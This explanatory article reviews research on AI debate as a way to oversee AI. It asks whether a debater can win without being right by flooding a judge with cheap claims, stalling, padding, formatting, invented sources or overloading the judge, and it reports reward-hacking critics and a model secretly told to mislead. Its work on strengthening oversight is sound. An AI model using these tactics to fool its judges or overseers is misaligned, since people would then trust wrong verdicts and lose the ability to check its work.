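# Resource asymmetry and endurance in AI debate: can a side win without being right?

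## What is AI debate, and what would it mean to win by outlasting the other side?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI models argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

People can train a system by showing it how to do a task. If they cannot do the task themselves, they can often still recognise success, as with a simulated robot learning a backflip. For some tasks, people can neither demonstrate the task nor judge the result. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot grade. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),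 trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a sound report from one that is merely plausible, the model learns to write plausible reports, whether or not they are sound. Debate adds an opponent with the same abilities as the model and a reason to find the report's flaws.

### The game and its central assumption

In the original protocol, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Debaters may choose their own answers, including the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that researchers can count how often the honest debater wins.

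AI debate relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their example about prime numbers shows how this could be true. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below a billion. The full list is too long for the opponent to read out in reply. But the rules make the debater also give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent picks a false half, the debater splits it again, and after about thirty splits they are disagreeing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The refutation is short because it follows one path through the argument and ignores the rest. It requires an opponent who can identify a false half at every split.

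Irving and colleagues tested the claim empirically in a small experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the picture. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The result is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and an attack and a reply each used exactly one. Neither condition is guaranteed when debaters argue in words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had language models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed, which supports the claim. But in side-by-side comparisons, a model grader preferred the arguments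 the models had written against their own beliefs.

### Debate for a verdict and debate for training

The simplest use of debate is to settle a question. Researchers measure its success by judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the truth. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no rebuttal. Their judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, with the help of human debaters who had. Judge accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. The consultant had twice the character limit of a single debater, so both conditions allowed the same amount of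 text per round.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with AI debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed with consultancy. Both debaters were copies of one model, and each had 100 words per turn, a limit meant to keep the judges' attention.

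Irving and colleagues, however, intended debate for training. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and nobody needs to run the debate once training is over. The UK AI Security Institute has outlined a safety case in which debate training is supposed to make an AI research agent honest enough not to sabotage its company's research. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on competition mathematics. A proposer writes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong, with one model learning both roles. A weaker judge model votes eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder.

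Proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's own answers that are correct, is the measure that matters here. In their post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a zealous defence attorney and discard its output after training.

Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can therefore differ. If critics make a judge so doubtful that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and four solutions in five are correct, its verdicts are right just 35% of the time. But a correct solution still earns four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so the proposer still has good reason to improve. Conversely, a judge may be right about 95% of the solutions it sees at first and wrong only about those written in a particular style. Training will then tend to push the proposer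 toward that style, and proposer accuracy will fall. So when a critic wins wrongly by sheer volume, that verdict is wrong, but training suffers only to the extent that correct and wrong solutions end up earning the same reward.

### Three ways to win without being right

A debater can produce more material than its opponent in the same number of turns. The extra material may help it win because the opponent has no room to answer it, or because the judge has a verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer text even when it is no better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests human judges for four biases, including this one. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, the critic's output grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem.

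A debater can also keep arguing for longer than the other side. Michael and colleagues list "prolonging the debate indefinitely" among the strategies that must not succeed if debate is to work. People discover this tactic without any training. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with human debaters on physics puzzles. When asked a direct question about a melting iceberg, a dishonest debater pretended not to understand it and replied with another question. Delay is hard to punish because some questions really do take too long to resolve within the format. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a position in the game of Go cannot be resolved in 100 moves, and prove it by holding out for 100 moves. This is an honest demonstration if both players are perfect, but with weaker players the judge cannot easily tell whether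 the question is deep or the debater is skilled at stalling.

The remaining way is to exhaust the judge, who may be unable to go on, or may stop reading carefully, while both debaters could continue. Michael and colleagues accounted for the judge's limited attention by deducting 0.05 points from the judge's score, but not the debaters', for each extra round. A judge who put 80% on the correct answer gained from another round only if it raised that figure to about 83%. Among the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38%, and stopped after one round, before either side could refute anything, in 25%. Human debates in the study averaged 2.7 rounds, so a judge's attention can fail well before anyone is worn out.

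Endurance is the ability to keep arguing after the opponent or the judge has run out of resources to continue. A debater doesn't need endurance to win by volume, because it can do so in a single long turn.

### Four asymmetries, and why equal copies are not equal

One debater may have the compute to think longer than the other, or the skill to argue better. Irving and colleagues warned that a debater that is too strong may tell lies its opponent cannot refute. Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the other debater brought up all the relevant criticisms.

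The rules of a debate may allow one side to write more than the other. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words but did not cap the proposer's solution.

Refuting a claim can take more work than making it. A sentence that takes a moment to write may need a paragraph to answer. In the extreme case, a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

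Both debaters draw on the judge's limited attention, and the one whose case takes more explaining runs short first. In theory, a judge needs to inspect very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. That saving depends on the debaters steering the judge to the decisive point, and it disappears if the judge tries to weigh the whole transcript.

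Using the same model on both sides removes differences in skill, but one side can still have other advantages. In the pixel experiment, both players used the same search program with the same budget per move, yet the honest player won the four-pixel game 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. The liar did not have to name its false digit in advance in that version. When it did, the gap shrank to 86.7% against 83.8%.

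Language models show the same position effect. In the 2025 experiments on questions of opinion, Carro and colleagues found a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters took turns, because that speaker sees the opposing argument first and gets the last word. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain their critic's advantage in a similar way. The critic tailors its attack to a finished solution, whereas the proposer must write something that will survive any attack. Having both sides speak at once, one of the remedies in the 2018 proposal, removes the last word but doesn't address claims that take less effort to make than to refute.

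### Twelve claims and four answers

Suppose a water company asks whether its new pump caused last winter's burst mains. The true answer is no. A hard frost burst them, and most of them are on a line the pump does not feed. Two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, with 240 words each per turn, and the honest debater speaks second.

The dishonest debater makes twelve claims of twenty words each. It says that the bursts began in the month the pump was switched on, that the manufacturer has recalled this pump, that a neighbouring town bought the same one and had bursts too, and that the new pump runs at a higher pressure than the old one. Eight more claims follow, about vibration, operators' complaints and the like. Each refutation takes sixty words, because the honest debater has to explain what is wrong and point to something the judge can trust. To answer the recall claim, for instance,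 it has to say that the recall covers an earlier model and give both model numbers. Four refutations fill the turn, leaving eight claims unanswered, and the honest debater has not yet mentioned the frost or the map of the mains. Barnes and colleagues saw something like this in debates between people, which seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack the dishonest case than when the roles were reversed.

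The debaters here have equal skill and equal space, and the honest one speaks last. The dishonest debater's only advantage is that refuting a claim takes three times as much space as making one.

Whether that is enough depends on how the judge treats unanswered points. If the judge counts them against the honest debater, the dishonest debater wins. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debating does penalise debaters who don't respond to every argument. They want the opposite rule, under which exposing one flaw is enough, however many arguments the opponent gave. The honest debater would then need only the first sixty words and could use the other 180 for the frost and the map.

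That rule suits a chain of reasoning, where one false step invalidates the conclusion. It suits the pump debate less well, because the twelve claims are separate pieces of evidence and refuting one leaves the other eleven intact. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when it is overstated. Without some such constraint, small effects on the judge add up. If each unanswered claim raises the judge's odds by 30%, eight of them turn even odds into about eight to one for the wrong answer.

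The four refuted claims give a careful judge only limited evidence about the other eight, because the honest debater chose those four and presumably chose the easiest to refute. The evidence would be much stronger if the judge had picked them at random. If six of the twelve claims were true, four picked at random would all be false only about 3% of the time.

More rounds help the honest debater only if the dishonest one has to stick to its original twelve claims. The honest debater, who answers four claims per turn, can then answer the remaining eight in two more turns. If the dishonest debater can add twelve new claims every turn, the number left unanswered grows by eight per round. After three rounds, the judge has 1,440 words to read and 36 claims to track, 24 of them unanswered.

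## What does extra length do to a judge?

After three rounds of the pump debate, the dishonest debater has made 36 claims. That much text could mislead a judge in three ways. The judge may have a verbosity bias and favor the longer case just because it is longer. Even without that bias, the judge may be swayed by the extra reasons, since twelve can look more convincing than four. The judge may also have too much to take in and miss a point it would have noticed in a shorter debate.

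The right remedy depends on which of these is at work. Correcting a judge's preference for long answers doesn't answer eight unanswered claims, and giving the honest debater more room to answer them makes an overloaded judge's job harder. Most experiments change the length and content of an argument together, so their results often fit more than one explanation.

### Human judges and the missing necklace

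*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests human judges on debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story. Each debate has six turns, in which each side sets out some facts, makes its accusation and then rebuts the other side. Judges earn a $0.50 bonus if they pick the side accusing the culprit.

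Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered versions, for 68 debates in all. In each altered version, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side either kept returning to one opening fact (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, described ordinary evidence in legal and technical jargon, or argued at greater length. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the altered versions and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right.

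Each of 369 people judged one debate. Taken together, the four manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate comes from a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

Side A speaks first. X is +1 if side A has the manipulated text, −1 if side B has it, and 0 in a plain debate. The fitted model predicts that side A wins 69.3% of verdicts when it has the manipulated text and 52.0% when side B has it. The reported shift is half of that gap.

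The raw figures are less even. Side A, which spoke first, won 70.8% of the verdicts in the plain debates and 66.9% when its own text was manipulated, so the manipulation did not help it. When side B's text was manipulated, A's share fell to 49.7%. Perhaps these tricks mainly help a side that would otherwise lose. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% could easily be several points too high.

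Extra length had the largest estimated effect of the four manipulations, at 11.1 points. Its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, which includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that length has an effect on its own. The experiment also does not show that length works better than the other manipulations, because the four estimates range from 7.1 to 11.1 points and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

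Even a firm result would not have shown a verbosity bias in the strict sense, because the longer version added substance rather than padding. It gave a second reason for both the accusation and the rebuttal, with facts from the story and an explanation of why they mattered. In a story about a stolen necklace, the main reason for suspecting an innocent colonel is that he visited a restroom from which the necklace was visible. The longer version adds that his baggy suit had large pockets. One judge, who read a debate in which the colonel's accuser had the longer text, wrongly sided with the accuser, but did so on the evidence that the pockets gave the colonel a better opportunity. Overload is also an unlikely explanation, since the longest debate was only about 830 words.

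The researchers also tested every altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on some judge, and an ordinary long-winded argument would probably have less effect. That doesn't apply to a debater trained to win, because training also reinforces whatever has worked on the judge, as it did with the increasingly long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

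Warning judges about long arguments may not help much. Length was the easiest manipulation to recognise, but only 35% of the people who saw it could say which side was using it. Across all four manipulations, judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges, but they were no more accurate. The manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so marking it down for its style lost them about as many correct verdicts as it gained.

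Speaking order appears to matter more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in debates on questions of opinion, where the second speaker had the advantage.

However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers never ran the same story in both orders. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories were not equally hard. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Speaking first may have helped, or the culprits in the first pair of stories may have been easier to spot, and with only four stories there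 is no way to tell which.

Judges of the plain debates were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so the manipulations had little accuracy to reduce.

### Padding and completeness

Testing whether a judge prefers length itself requires making an answer longer without making it better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with AI judges and 50 pairs of answers to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. A model wrote a short answer, then an expanded one that elaborated on it without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. In 16 pairs the expanded answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored every pair by which answer was actually longer.

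For a second set of 25 pairs, Soumik instead took thorough answers of about 485 words and cut them off at roughly 40% of their length. The longer answer in these pairs is better, so a good judge should choose it. A judge that favors length regardless of content will prefer the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that responds to content will choose the complete answers but show no preference for the padded ones.

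The padding score in the table is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, chose the shorter one in 20% and called the rest ties would score +0.40.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
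| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three of them also favoured padding. This is clear evidence that some AI judges prefer length itself, but not all do. The scores near zero don't mean much individually, since −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50. The tests also date from April to June 2025, and current judges may behave differently. The need to measure verbosity bias for each judge should carry over, because neither its size nor its direction can be assumed.

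The step-by-step column shows that telling judges to analyse both answers before deciding raised GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26 and did not lower any judge's score. This is surprising because the instruction seems likely to reduce superficial preferences. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a small judge model, Qwen 3 4B. The researchers took pairs in which one answer was known to be worse and had another model lengthen the worse one. The judge's consistency score was 73.9 out of 100 when it answered immediately and 83.5 when it reasoned first. On the hardest chat comparisons, the score rose from 59.5 to 71.9.

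These results are compatible. In Jayarao and colleagues' pairs, the long answer contained a fault, which a judge that reasons is more likely to find. Soumik's padded pairs contained no fault, so a judge looking for a difference could easily favor the longer answer as more thorough. If that is right, reasoning protects a judge against padding around a mistake it can see, but offers less protection when the judge cannot check the claims itself. People propose debate for questions of that second kind.

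Formatting swayed Soumik's judges more than length did. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and bold type to the one in plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. Two human annotators, given 30 of these pairs, chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time. So a debater held to a word limit could still gain an advantage through formatting.

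### One long wrong answer among short ones

Comparing two answers to a question differs from judging an argument in which someone is trying to mislead. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the second. In its experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading the opinions of five other models, one of which had secret instructions to defend a particular wrong answer. That model's argument was first one sentence long, then three sentences, five sentences, one paragraph and finally three paragraphs.

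On most tasks, the deciding model became less accurate as the wrong argument got longer. On questions about short passages that test for social stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy as the deciding model fell by 3 to 4 points between the shortest and the longest argument. The larger Qwen2.5 14B hardly changed when the passage left the question open and the right answer was "unknown". But when the passage stated the answer, three paragraphs of wrong argument lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. In one such case, the long argument was that the passage did not contain enough information. The deciding model accepted this and repeated the argument's wording, although other models had each given the correct answer in one sentence.

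A second dissenter lowered accuracy more than a longer speech did. On passages about gender that stated the answer, Qwen2.5 14B was right 83.4% of the time when none of the five opinions was wrong, 81.4% when there was one wrong opinion of a single sentence, and 65.1% when there were two wrong opinions. Two-sided debate largely prevents this tactic because a debater cannot add speakers, though a debater can still present one point as several independent ones.

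This experiment is better evidence about content than about length. The instructions allowed the misleading model to invent authorities and cite false sources, and it could fit far more of these into three paragraphs than into one sentence. Some of the effect may come from a preference for long text, but the design does not separate the two. The conditions also favoured the misleading model, because nobody replied to it and the deciding model had to answer without explaining its reasoning. The experiment resembles the part of the pump debate in which eight claims stand unanswered, and it suggests that an AI judge gives such claims some weight even when the correct answer is available to it.

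### More arguments or better ones?

Psychologists were studying the effects of argument quantity and quality separately long before AI debate. *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) had students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new university exam requirement. Some students believed the exam might apply to them, while others believed it would come in too late to affect them.

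Students with nothing at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who might have to sit the exam were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but less by nine weak arguments than by three.

Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is that readers who don't much care use the number of arguments as a shortcut, while readers who care think about each argument, so every additional weak one gives them something else to object to. In another of their experiments, students with nothing at stake found three strong arguments plus three weak ones more convincing than the three strong ones alone, but for students with something at stake, the weak ones added nothing.

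This suggests that making many weak claims is a gamble. The twelve claims in the pump debate should impress a judge who is skimming and annoy one who is reading closely. Paying judges for correct verdicts, as in the detective study, ought to make them read more closely.

But motivation only helps a reader who can tell a weak argument from a strong one. The students were judging arguments about university exams, a subject they knew well, and the researchers had written the weak ones to be weak. A judge who knows nothing about pumps may read the claim about the manufacturer's recall carefully and still think it is a good point. Twelve specious arguments may persuade that judge as much as twelve strong ones would.

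Something like this seems to happen when people talk to AI systems about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved. They also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. This measure accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the models and methods they tried. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade.

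The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce many factual claims apparently starts to include false ones. People responded to the number of factual claims and could not easily tell which ones to discount. The study did not find that being false made a claim more persuasive.

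This effect comes from information, or at least the appearance of it. A preference for length would not explain it, because a conversation can be dense without being long. A word limit is therefore an incomplete defence, since a debater can pack more claims into fewer words.

Debate relies on an opponent to point out false claims, and this experiment had none. An opponent might not have been able to check them all, since checking a statistic takes longer than inventing one. The experiment also measured changes of opinion on political questions, most of which have no correct answer, so its results can't show how many participants ended up further from the truth.

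### Can a judge be worn out?

The best-known evidence that judges tire comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose two daily food breaks divided their work into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers proposed that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that a tired judge falls back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

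The order of the hearings was not random, so the parole result doesn't by itself show that a debater defending the status quo could win by talking until just before a break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners who had no lawyer last. Those prisoners win parole less often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

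Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, found another explanation that doesn't require tiredness. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. If judges avoid starting cases that look likely to run into the break, the cases they hear in the last few minutes will be mostly quick ones, and therefore mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a large part of the drop, so the original study probably greatly overstated the effect of fatigue.

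Later tests have not supported the idea of decision fatigue. The theory behind it holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that each effort uses up. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested that theory with more than 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare*, studied nurses who answer a medical telephone line and decide how urgently each caller needs care. Chance largely determines which nurse takes which call. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and found no sign that the nurses' decisions changed in the way decision fatigue predicts. They do not rule out a weaker effect, or one confined to particular settings.

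So there is little reason to expect human judges to become reliably worse over a day of separate cases, but one very long case may be different. A judge may stop reading out of impatience rather than exhaustion. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, some judges stopped after one round, when they can hardly have been exhausted. The judges who missed a clear argument by the honest debater look more like they were overloaded, though they may equally have been careless.

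An AI judge can start each debate with no trace of the previous one, so it does not tire from case to case, but it has trouble with long inputs. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) had four models rank the arguments in debates from strongest to weakest. It compared their rankings with those of a formal method that starts every argument at the same strength, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one, with strong attackers counting for more than weak ones. The formal method was given a map of which arguments supported or attacked which, while the models had to work this out from the text.

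Three of the debates were the acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, which contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With simple instructions, the models averaged 0.25 on the 11-argument act, 0.10 on the 39-argument act and −0.02 on the 33-argument act. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the averages rose to 0.43, 0.33 and 0.28.

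The pump debate reaches 36 claims after three rounds, about as many as the long acts, where models with simple instructions ranked the arguments little better than at random. But the three acts differ in more than length, and the long ones may have more tangled arguments. The decline also isn't smooth, since the models did slightly better with 39 arguments than with 33. The models are from 2024, and the researchers tested how well they ranked arguments, not how often they would have chosen the right side.

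Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They gave models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and lengthened the input with irrelevant material. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could still find and repeat all the information they needed. It fell even when the added material was blank space, which cannot persuade anyone, so that drop reflects overload rather than persuasion. The tasks were not debates, but a judge also has to keep track of the relevant facts and reason from them.

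Overloading the judge helps the dishonest debater even if the confusion isn't biased towards either side. If a judge is right in 80% of short debates, but loses track in a third of long ones and guesses at random, its accuracy in long debates drops to 70%. The dishonest debater then wins 30% of debates instead of 20%, even if the judge believes none of the additional text. So debaters have a reason to make a debate long and confusing if they expect to lose, and to keep it short if they expect to win. This only holds if the judge does better than chance when it isn't confused. If a judge already gets a kind of question wrong more often than right, as the human judges did in one of the detective stories, some confusion would help the honest side.

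## Do more rounds or a stronger debater favour the true side?

In the pump debate, more rounds helped the honest debater only if the dishonest one stopped adding claims. Researchers have tried more rounds, longer arguments and stronger debaters in real debates, using people or AI models that they did not train during the study.

Most of these experiments gave both sides the extra rounds or skill, so they test whether the true side does better when both debaters argue longer or better. Testing whether a debater can win by having more of either than its opponent requires unequal sides, and only a few experiments have had them.

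### From one turn to as many as the judge wants

The first experiments used very short debates. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two studies, one with single-turn debates and one with two-turn debates, in which people argued over multiple-choice questions about long passages. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that several later debate studies also used. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that these debaters faced at most one refutation, so they had little need to make claims they could defend. The judges could also skim the whole passage for 90 seconds, and may have relied on that more than on the debaters.

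In their own study a year later, Michael and colleagues removed the fixed limit on rounds and let the judge decide after each one whether to continue, so a debater could never count on a false claim going unanswered. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of software-verified quotations. Judges were 84% accurate, but the open-ended format may not be the reason. These judges also could not skim the story and could ask questions, and either change could have made the debaters more useful.

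These debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the people on both sides, debates lasted 3.8 rounds instead of 2.7, and accuracy was 78% instead of 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra rounds are of little use to a judge if the debaters add nothing new, and GPT-4 often repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared earlier, compared with 3% in debates between people.

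Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches than honest ones, so the researchers showed the judge both speeches at once to keep the delay from revealing the liar. In the pump debate, a false claim took less effort to make than to answer, but in these debates the dishonest side seems to have needed more effort, presumably because it had to fit its case around a text that its opponent could quote.

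Michael and colleagues warn that the 84% may partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest debaters, who may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. The design also left little room for endurance. Only the judge could end a debate, so a dishonest debater could not hold out longer than the judge was willing to listen.

### More rounds between AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters argue about QuALITY questions. The debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and a tool for certifying quotations.

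The researchers then varied the number of rounds from one to six. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed accurate as the debates went on, but the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round. A six-round debate can run to 1,800 words, so the weaker judge may have lost track of the arguments.

Khan and colleagues suggest instead that the wrong side becomes more persuasive to AI judges as the rounds continue. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo score the arguments each debater was considering, its scores rose over successive rounds for the honest debater and fell for the dishonest one. If a weak judge gets worse even as the wrong side's arguments become less convincing, confusion looks like the better explanation. The scores came from a strong model, though, and a weak judge may find different arguments convincing.

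With human judges, the researchers varied the length of arguments rather than the number of rounds. In one experiment, some debates had 80 to 110 words per argument and others had 300 to 350. Human accuracy in non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% in all their main experiments, including this one, so tripling the length for both sides cannot have made a large difference. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

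Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. In about five million model calls, they found that the number of turns had little effect on judge accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debates that had only opening statements with debates that also had rebuttals. In the settings where debate helped the judge, the verdict was the same with or without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

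So when both sides get extra rounds, the honest side gains little and, unless the judge is weak, loses little. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit extra rounds, and most had a limit on how much they could write per turn, so the results are weak evidence about an opponent that adds twelve new claims every round.

### Stronger debaters on both sides

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to get debaters of different strengths without training any. A model writes N versions of its next argument and submits the one that a second model rates most persuasive. Like the judge, the second model is not given the story. With N set to 16, a debater generates sixteen times as much text as it submits, and a word limit on the debate does not restrict this extra text.

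The researchers measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They built twenty debaters from four models, and each debater played four matches against different opponents. The ratings are the numbers that best predict the results under this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer and one for debates in which it defended the wrong answer. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer. The gap was wider for stronger debaters, so added strength helped correct answers more than wrong ones.

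The researchers measured judge accuracy in separate matches between two copies of the same debater. Accuracy rose with the debater's rating. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments on each side, AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. So persuasiveness improved the judge's accuracy only when an equally persuasive opponent could respond.

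In 67% of the debates where human judges reached the wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Often the debater had left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. A more capable debater should make that mistake less often.

The result depends partly on a tool that let debaters prove a quotation was genuine. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell because the dishonest side could lie more easily. The result also depends on what "stronger" means. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the arguments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between strength and accuracy weakened. Arguments that persuade one model may not help another reach the right answer.

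The judges in these experiments also lacked the story, so almost anything a debater quoted was new to them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included many questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Stronger debaters still improved judge accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies, and best-of-N had little effect. On these questions, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

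Debaters may also improve faster than their judges. Engels and colleagues (2025) used debate and three other games to study how oversight works as the gap in ability grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given gap, but in all four games success became less likely as the supervised model grew stronger.

### When only one side is stronger

Parrish, Michael, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues designed their debates so that neither debater had more turns or more skill. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in 2024, set stronger debaters against weaker ones to calculate ratings. But Khan and colleagues' main finding, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, comes from matches between equally strong debaters.

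The ratings still let us estimate what would happen if a strong debater lied and a weak one told the truth. When choosing from 16 arguments, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated −60. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, the correct side won about 76% of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point rating advantage for being right. If a debater's overall rating is halfway between its honest and dishonest ratings, GPT-4-Turbo's rating is about 241 when it argues for the correct side and 41 when it argues for the wrong one.

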